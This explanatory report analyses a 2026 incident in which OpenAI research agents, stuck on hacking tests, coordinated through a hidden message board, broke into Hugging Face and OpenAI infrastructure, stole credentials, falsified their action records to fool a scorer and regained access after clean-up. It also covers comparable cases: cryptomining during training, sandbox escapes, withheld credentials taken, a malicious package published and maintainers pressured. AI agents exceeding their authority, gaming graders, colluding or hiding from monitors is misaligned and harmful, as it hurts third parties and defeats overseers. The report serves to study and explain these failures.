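### 19 July: access from material left behind

Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key in a part of the repository that anyone could read. Earlier agents had left it there encrypted, along with the means to decrypt it and code for making credentials. The new agents made themselves an administrator credential, and the repository accepted it.

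OpenAI had trained this model differently, although it belonged to the same family as the company's next release, Astra. The new agents did not have to rediscover the flaw or steal anything from the repository's protected parts. The earlier agents had stored their advantage in the environment, so it outlasted them, much as the plotting library stayed on the machine after the rainfall chart was finished. Stopping an agent, or even replacing its model, therefore does not remove what it has left there for later agents.

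The agents then gained full administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's own cloud. They read 956 entries in the store where OpenAI kept passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Separately that day, agents used a published flaw in the operating system to escape from a container on the machines that ran the repository.

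### Detection and clean-up

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, connected several signs of an intruder. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

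OpenAI learned of the intrusion from this disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity linked to the repository. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 stored secrets, gained control of a host machine and created another administrator account.

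On 20 July, nine days after the first agent had got private data out of Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to help revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

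In the first hours of that day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six containers that agents had started in the cluster. OpenAI's log of key events records the creation of only three agent-made administrator accounts, so its report includes most of the 22 only in the total.

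OpenAI then rebuilt the affected cluster and removed Artifactory from the research environment. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every agent running on the family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version in use. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company also paused some of its training for two weeks.

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Tampering could have affected the many people outside the company who download models from there.

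### What lasted

| What the agents obtained | Which kind of case | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Message board in OpenAI's repository | Granted tool, unintended use | Lost on 6 July, replaced on 8 July, disabled on 20 July |
| Mailboxes, file sharing and other improvements to the board | Tools built from what they had | As long as the second board |
| Internet access through the repository | Taken against the owner's will | Lost on 6 July, regained on 8 July, blocked on 20 July |
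| Hugging Face users' tokens | Left open by mistake | Hugging Face revoked at least some in July; no end date reported for those found in May |
| Application hosted on Hugging Face in May | Tool built with access left open by mistake | Not reported |
| Restricted datasets whose owners approved a request | Third-party grant, at least once under a false identity | Not reported |
| Administrator rights over the repository | Taken against the owner's will | Lost on 5 July, regained on 13 July and again on 19 July, removed on 20 July |
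| Storage account at Organization 1 | Left open by mistake | In use until 13 July |
| Computing in a Modal customer's container | Left open by mistake, then taken against the owner's will | About four days |
| Control inside Hugging Face | Taken against the owner's will | About two days, but agents had already copied data out |
| Control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud | Taken against the owner's will | Less than a day |

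The agents held few of their gains for long without interruption, but they recovered the ones they needed most. They lost internet access and administrator rights in the first clean-up and regained both within eight days by new routes. Judging the first clean-up only by how long each foothold survived would therefore overstate its success.

The table also shows how much the agents depended on other people's carelessness. They took control of Hugging Face's systems against its will, but they started with tokens that users had left in public, and they used a storage account and a computing service that were open in much the same way. Better security at OpenAI would have kept the agents from reaching any of these, but better security at Hugging Face alone would not have protected the storage account or the computing service.

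### Whether the agents copied any model weights

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that agents copied model weights or ran a language model on a machine they had taken over. OpenAI mentions the research models' weights only in describing its clean-up, when it moved them to restricted storage. The agents used the outside computers to run commands, store files and reach the internet.

There is no sign of self-replication, as Pan and colleagues define it, in this incident. The agents had no obvious use for a copy, since their aim was to pass a test and OpenAI was already running thousands of others like them. The fact that they didn't make one is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have.

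OpenAI also does not say that it checked for copied weights and ruled this out. The most worrying access came on 19 July, when agents controlled a cluster and had read hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI does not say whether any of those secrets could have given access to weights. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because the extent of the breach was outside their remit.

### How far to trust the two reports

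Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they saw date from 7 July or later. OpenAI is therefore the main source for the first message board in May and the events of 19 July. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their own report, though they write that, apart from the cases they note, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

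The records became more complete as the work went on. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

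Wijk and colleagues tested this set by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They found the likely author of 99 and conclude that their agents wrote well over 95% of the messages, but with a sample of 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%. They estimate that they had records of slightly over 90% of the activity itself, since many transcripts had gaps. Agents had also tampered with some of the records, although the cases they found were small tests.

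A bigger weakness is that AI models did most of the reading. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyze them. The investigators could check only part of the more than a thousand pages these agents wrote. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the model's summaries were too charitable to the agents in the incident, and they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

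These problems affect some findings much more than others. Message counts come from the stored board, and any error in them would probably be small. The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement of what each agent was doing, so it is better treated as an estimate.

OpenAI had access to far more, including its own systems and staff, but it was investigating itself. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the key findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents and included little of the technical evidence that Hugging Face published in a later, fuller account. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of much of what happened on its own machines.

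The evidence for the break-in at Hugging Face is stronger. Four days before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, Hugging Face described the uploaded dataset, the stolen credentials and the spread through several clusters. It first disclosed only "several credentials", far fewer than OpenAI later listed, but its staff were still assessing the damage. Although the two companies had different reasons to play the incident down, they agree on how the agents got in and roughly how far they went.

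## Why the agents went beyond what they were given

OpenAI gave each agent a problem from ExploitGym and instructions that only one route to the solution would count. About 700 of the agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI can repair the test if a fault in it caused this, but if the cause lies in the models, the same behaviour could appear in work unrelated to hacking.

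Several causes probably acted together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI is the only source on that question.

### Tasks that no model had solved

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must use the given flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some of the flaws can't be used this way. The agent that started the main message board asked other agents for ideas only after it had worked out that its flaw was one of these. Its target program threw away everything the flawed part produced, so the flaw could not reveal anything.

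When OpenAI checked its records, it found that no model had ever produced the right flag for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

(0.93 / 0.22) ÷ (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47.

This may be partly because an agent that can't solve its task has longer to come across the board. It may continue until its budget runs out, while an agent that solves its task stops.

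But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. Even if there were only 20,000 agents, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 of them would have had an unsolved task, far more than the 1,200 or so that used the main board.

Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, which gave them the flag for every task. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI wasn't checking how they got them. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face two days later, largely to learn about the check they expected.

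### Persistence and long runs

OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. The share of agents that used the board rose with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons.

This doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model less scrupulous, because longer runs would produce more oversteps even if the agent's chance of overstepping in any given hour stayed the same. At a constant 0.5% per hour, the chance that an agent has overstepped at least once is about 5% after ten hours and 39% after a hundred, and many of these agents ran for days. Either way, an operator's short tests would make the agent look safer than it is over a week.

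About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which seems to point to its training in persistence as a cause. But OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare how often each model's agents went beyond what they were given.

### Rewards for going out of bounds

Models like these learn partly through reinforcement learning. They attempt tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. When a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

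In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a local social media site and make the post show a particular time. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and used them to take control of the system and change the time. It received the reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and also received the reward.

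When a task has no legitimate solution, going out of bounds is the only way to earn a reward, so it is the only behaviour that a reward can reinforce. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at such a task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average, as one common method does. Fifteen attempts stay within bounds and score 0, and one goes out of bounds and scores 1. The average is 1/16, so training strengthens the out-of-bounds behaviour in proportion to 15/16 and slightly weakens the behaviour in the other attempts.

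What OpenAI found in its training records fits this account. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents became more likely to probe infrastructure outside their task. Cheating in general also increased, though most of it was milder, such as finding answers on public websites. OpenAI points out that users often want clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line in training between an acceptable shortcut and cheating.

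The research model had also trained while agents were using the first message board and getting online through the repository, so it may have learned some of its July behavior in May and June.

Rewarded probing is the best explanation of why the agents searched for ways out, but the direct evidence is only a trend. OpenAI has not reported training a second copy of the model without the faulty rewards to see whether it behaves better. The nearest substitute is a test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, Astra. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted extra flags in the surrounding test software, which an agent could reach only by attacking something outside its task. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of runs. Astra never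 did, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

In nearly every attempt, Astra failed the task and did not cheat, so a hopeless task doesn't force a model to overstep. OpenAI says Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks but did not include situations built to resemble this test. This is evidence that training affects whether a model oversteps, provided Astra behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

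*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that. It argues that the test is easy to recognise and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. It adds that Astra's advantage shrinks in more realistic settings. In OpenAI's simulated office work, the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. Under the confirmation rules that users get by default, it fell only from 8.0% to 3.0%. Astra still looks better in all these comparisons, but the drop to zero may not carry over to other work.

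### Messages from other agents

The board also drew agents into the attack. After one agent got private files out of Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, the share of the board's established users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents may have treated messages as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and it thinks this training led to improvised messaging. In training, agents sometimes left notes in shared storage for their own use, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messaging stayed fairly steady, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

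OpenAI later tested the effect of messages directly by giving agents a browsing task with no internet connection and a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. The test shows that a message from an unknown agent can lead Sol to do something its user never asked for. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to bring out the behaviour.

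The agents in July even took risks for one another. Some that were close to finishing set up scripts to report on the scorer after the agents themselves had stopped running, when the information could help only others. Many volunteers for these experiments thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to reject them. The agent that had proposed the scripts removed its own shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

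Contact with other agents could also restrain an agent. One agent considered using the email credentials it had found to ask a dataset's owner for access, and asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face tokens and built the malicious dataset vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

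Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents did so. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
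| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. The investigators did not check the labels in detail. They also found the two leading reasons hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer worked. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what caused its behaviour.

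The agents had not simply misunderstood their task. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment.

Knowing this rarely changed what agents did. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use the stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Giving agents an obvious way to report a problem would take little effort and might help the second group.

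### Access as a means to a score

An agent might seek access because it would help its score, or regardless of whether it helped with anything. If the agent is only trying to help its score, it should stop seeking access that proves useless for that purpose. Otherwise, it would keep acquiring more access.

Most of the evidence from July suggests that the agents wanted access as a means to an end. The agent that coordinated much of the board's work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between it and the programs they had to attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and in every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

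But 66 of the 100 agents also showed a general interest in credentials and infrastructure. The agent that first ran a command inside Hugging Face hoped that what it found could "help broader ecosystem". Passwords and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that cares only about its score may gather them as much as one that wants them for their own sake. One way to distinguish the two would be to tell agents that they had passed and see whether they carried on. The July events didn't provide this test, because the agents didn't know that the flags they already had would have been enough.

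*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a post by Redwood Research, calls the motive "score-seeking" and argues that it is dangerous enough by itself, because a sufficiently capable model might find that the most reliable way to get a high score is to take control away from the people who award it. A reader replies in a comment on the Redwood Research blog that score-seeking is inferred rather than observed, and that the path from there to a takeover is a coherent threat model but isn't established by this incident. The reader is right about the evidence, but the post's argument is about what stronger models could do with the same motive, which the incident can't settle.

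*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this incident, and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The essay asks whether an agent would resist being turned off if shutdown would keep it from getting a good score. Wijk and colleagues could not answer this because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how far the agents would have gone in other circumstances.

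### The hundredfold reduction

OpenAI argues that its customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. With the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from OpenAI's products, the rate could be less than a hundredth of what it was with the simpler prompts the company uses in research.

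OpenAI made this measurement itself, calls the experiments preliminary, and gives neither the rates nor the number of runs. Its report mentions ChatGPT's harness in one place and the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. The report's phrase "can drop" may describe the best result rather than a typical one. All the tasks came from ExploitGym, so the reduction might be larger or smaller in ordinary work.

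The number of oversteps left after a hundredfold cut depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If the starting rate were close to Sol's 55.4% in the test with planted flags, the cut would bring it to about 0.55%, or one run in 180. A thousand runs would then produce five or six oversteps, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same kind of test, which would make little difference.) Everyday tasks presumably start from a much lower rate. If the product's prompt cut that rate from one session in 10,000 to one in a million, ten million sessions would still include about ten oversteps.

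The harm from ten oversteps is harder to estimate. A hundredth of the 700 attackers is seven, and a single agent found the tokens that the rest used, so seven might be enough to find them. But seven agents might never have found one another, so the harm could fall by more than a factor of a hundred.

The measurement is also weak evidence about OpenAI's own research, where the incident happened. The company tests models without production safeguards on purpose, to find out everything they can do.

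OpenAI's second argument is about automatic review, in which another model checks commands that need extra permissions before they run. OpenAI applied it to records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The attack was a chain of steps, so blocking one necessary step could have stopped it. However, the agents in those records were not facing a reviewer and might have adapted to one. In a separate test, Sol tried to get round the reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, while Astra never did. The review might also have missed posts to the message board, because agents needed no extra permissions to post there.

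Somebody also has to act on a warning. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects them to pause a run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That change may matter as much as the monitoring.

### An outlier or a warning

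OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew models away from their goals. This description has considerable merit, because few customers run tens of thousands of agents for days on hacking problems, with safeguards off and a shared repository through which the agents can find each other.

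The combination is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because impossible tasks kept agents running and long runs gave them time to find the board. OpenAI's list omits the rewards for probing, which its own report documents. A model carries habits learned in training beyond any one test's tasks and budgets. The first message board, in May, grew out of tasks unrelated to hacking.

Other tests suggest that the scale of the incident was more unusual than the behaviour. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Sol attacked a system other than the intended target in about half of the cyber test runs where it cheated. With the cheating rate of 12.6% given earlier, that is about 6% of all Sol's runs. Astra may also have this problem, as the LessWrong post cites the Institute's finding that it took malicious actions in up to 12% of simulated runs where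 it was unclear whether internet access was allowed.

Cotra, speaking for herself rather than for METR, considers the incident a major warning shot. Six months earlier, the typical known case of reward hacking was a single agent that edited its tests or opened an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days and accepted losses for the group. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said she was surprised by "how obsessively" they thought about the scorer. She called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

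Her argument about security is strong, and the events of July support it, since agents got back online within two days of OpenAI's first repairs. Her forecast is much less certain. She extrapolates a trend from very few cases and assumes that agents' motives will grow more ambitious along with their skills, whereas Astra's results suggest that training can make motives less ambitious. The agents in July also made little effort to hide from people, as they would have to do to sustain a hidden operation.

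The two readings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's mainly concerns how likely its current products are to do this, and it is probably right that the risk per run is far lower than it was in July. Cotra's concerns what happens if developers keep training models that pursue high scores this aggressively, and a low rate in today's products doesn't answer that question. The most useful experiment would be to rerun the research model with only solvable tasks, or with no way to reach other agents, and see which change affects its behavior. Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI's researchers could do this during the investigation, because OpenAI had deactivated the model.

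## Other cases in 2025 and 2026

Agents from at least three developers have now obtained things nobody gave them, outside experiments designed to tempt them. This happened in training, in testing and in everyday work by a developer's own staff. These cases weigh against OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face incident as an outlier, though they are smaller than that July attack, and in several of them the agent had much less to overcome.

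### ROME: mining on the training servers

By the time of its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 leading systems and had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself. The main case from that year doesn't contradict this, because it involved computing power and network access, not self-copying.

A team was training ROME, a model for programming and other multi-step work, on Alibaba Cloud servers, where its agents could use tools and run code inside a sandbox. The cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a misconfigured network. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records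 and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an AI agent expanded its affordances in two ways. It opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone there control the machine despite the firewall. It also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either action, and neither was needed for the agent's tasks.

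The agent did not obtain new processors. In that respect it resembles the agent that kept notes in the office calendar, but here the owner would clearly have said no. The outside connection went further because the sandbox was supposed to prevent it.

The team calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, meaning that they served some other goal. It is hard to see which goal the mining served, because coins don't raise the score on a programming task. The agent may instead have run outside software with a miner hidden in it. The team saw the agent start the steps that "led to" the traffic, but that would be true in either case. A hidden miner wouldn't explain the connection, which the team says the agent both set up and used. The team gives no number of episodes and no transcript of one, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The match between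 the alarms and the agent's actions is still good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, whatever its reason.

### Mythos Preview: an escape on request

In a 2026 test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox after a simulated user told it to. The user had given the model a secured computer that could reach only a few chosen services, and had also told it to find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model reached the open internet and sent the researcher an unexpected email.

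Anthropic describes the episode in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on its tests of a new model. The escape is evidence only of capability, because the model was asked to attempt it. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites to show that it had succeeded, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic adds that the weights were on a separate system and that the model did not demonstrate any ability to reach them.

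The same system card has a better example of unrequested access. Early versions of the model searched the computer's running programs for credentials, and in several cases got some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services, the system that stores source code, and Anthropic's own models. One version used a tool meant only for editing files to run arbitrary programs. Another altered a running MCP server to try to change where the server sent its data. Occasionally the model had already received a warning from the harness not to work around the obstacle.

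Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in its staff's use of the model, some of which involved no new access. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it also stopped everyone else's similar evaluations. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned task and had no hidden aim. Most of the staff's tasks were presumably not hacking tests, which is relevant to whether such cases are outliers.

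It also found that every version of Mythos Preview looked less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests that isolated the model's propensities. The incidents are consistent with those results, because a model that attempts an overstep half as often but succeeds three times as often when it tries would complete 50% more of them. But the tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and the incidents arose in such sessions. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. It has not seen behaviour this severe from the final version, but doesn't think the tendency is completely gone.

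### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

All four happened in tests built by Irregular, the company behind the kelp experiment. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and a flag to retrieve from a target machine. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products.

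| Model | What it gained | What it made of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | An account on a public package repository, then a security company's credentials and access to its database | Argued that the internet it had reached was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Credentials and several hundred rows of live data from a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
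| Internal research model (one run) | Entry to one company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Took the internet for a replica, later realised it was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Entry to third parties' systems | Had tried to abort the task and could not |

Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet open by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out to reach it. The statement that there was no access was a false description, not a rule against using it. However, the models did break in to take the companies' credentials and data.

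In the most elaborate case, Mythos 5 set out to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, to get the fictional company to install it. Publishing required an account, the account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number, which cost money. Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. Then it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, so it no longer needed the money. In the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed the package, 15 real computers installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. That computer leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the security company's database.

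The safeguard on the money worked, which offers some reassurance about relying on owners to guard their money. But it made little difference because someone else was giving away a substitute.

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up and wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. In September, after a closer study, it withdrew much of this defence in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5's run from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate instances of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time and out of context, were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic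 concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Agents in experiments may reason the same way, but Mythos 5 did so on the live internet, where the harm was real.

The September study also weakened July's most encouraging finding. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal one, stopped by itself once it realised its target was real. When the researchers reran that part of the attack, the model usually carried on. Opus 4.7 responded better to a different kind of evidence, going ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

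### One run in 23,500, or four in five

The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic then built an imitation of the faulty test, in which the only solution was outside the stated scope. In this imitation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

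The figures are compatible because the 80% applies only to one unusual situation. Presumably that situation never arose in most of the 141,006 runs, because the model could reach its intended target or found no open connection. Since the model seldom had occasion to attack a stranger, a developer who saw only the first figure could wrongly conclude that it was very unlikely to do so.

The 30% figure is harder to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world, and the events of July justify that caution.

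### A test that granted the internet

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, and again without the usual safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 actions, most by Mythos 5 and only a couple by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

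Scientific American reports that Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created fake online identities, and tried to pressure one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. It was trying to get a human grant through deception. Sharkey and colleagues had imagined an agent that manipulates its own researchers into giving it an internet connection, whereas Mythos 5 already had a connection and targeted a stranger. An approval obtained this way would look just like a real one in the project's records, which would make it hard to distinguish granted from ungranted access by reading logs.

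### Agents sent to fetch statistics

In most of the tests in Anthropic's and the institute's cases, models were told to hack, so a model that attacked the wrong target was still doing the kind of task it had been given. OpenAI's agents were gathering data, a task that did not call for hacking.

Researchers led by Transluce, a lab that investigates how AI systems behave, studied the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web pages on request and checks them for threats. About 30,000 of its scans between November 2025 and September 2026 may have come from agents, though the evidence for the earliest ones is weaker. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents used the service to open pages that their own restrictions blocked. On 6 March 2026, for example, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement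 statistics requested them directly, then through a service that turns web pages into text, and finally with a small program it had written and sent through the scanner.

Agents also tried to hack three sites that publish data: the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA in May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in June. They made few attempts, and Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any worked. OpenAI confirmed all three incidents, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026).

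A week later, the researchers published a second set of cases in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site through a Portuguese web archive. The requests included one crude attempt to break in, which failed. The data the agents sought match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of finding obscure facts. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those fit the question.

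This is strong evidence that the assignment was harmless. In another case, which the researchers do not confidently attribute to OpenAI, agents looking for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which carried attacks.

OpenAI has disclosed that its agents used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. According to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), the company says the information was public and that it found no use of the Commission's credentials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the wider review covered agents' internet use "during training and evaluation", so these were apparently not customers' agents.

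No one has shown that the attempted break-ins gained the agents anything. But the agents used the scanner and the archive for months to open pages that their sandbox was meant to block. The message board inside OpenAI's package repository was also one of many places where agents communicated. They made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, and used it to swap advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors, according to Fortune (2026). Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that agents had used more than ten other sites in the same way, and judged that this "falls short of hacking".

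These cases suggest that hacking tests alone don't explain the July attack. Some agents tried to break into a site because they were having difficulty finding a number. The cases don't show that agents on such tasks would go as far as the July agents did. The known attempts were few and crude, and a site with ordinary defences could withstand them.

### Taken, or left open

DseWiki lets anybody edit its pages, so at first the agents had the same permission as any other visitor. In June, the moderators began deleting the agents' pages, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The agents' later edits were technically no different, but they now went against the owners' clear wishes.

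The case of the keys to an FBI crime-statistics site is more like that of the Hugging Face tokens. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had searched the web for exposed keys and reused them to get data from the site, Fortune (2026) reported two days after its article on the wiki. Someone had left one of the keys on an obscure code-sharing page.

The most disputed case involves an Australian government site with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had gained "unauthorized access" to non-public files by getting around repeated refusals. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that a journalist later looked at archived copies of the site and found that its code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may simply have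 gone to that address.

If so, the files were left open. A human researcher could fairly be criticized for continuing after the refusals, but a website may also refuse a request because it is badly formed, and trying again is then reasonable. The agent's logs would show which happened here, but neither OpenAI nor the government has released them. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

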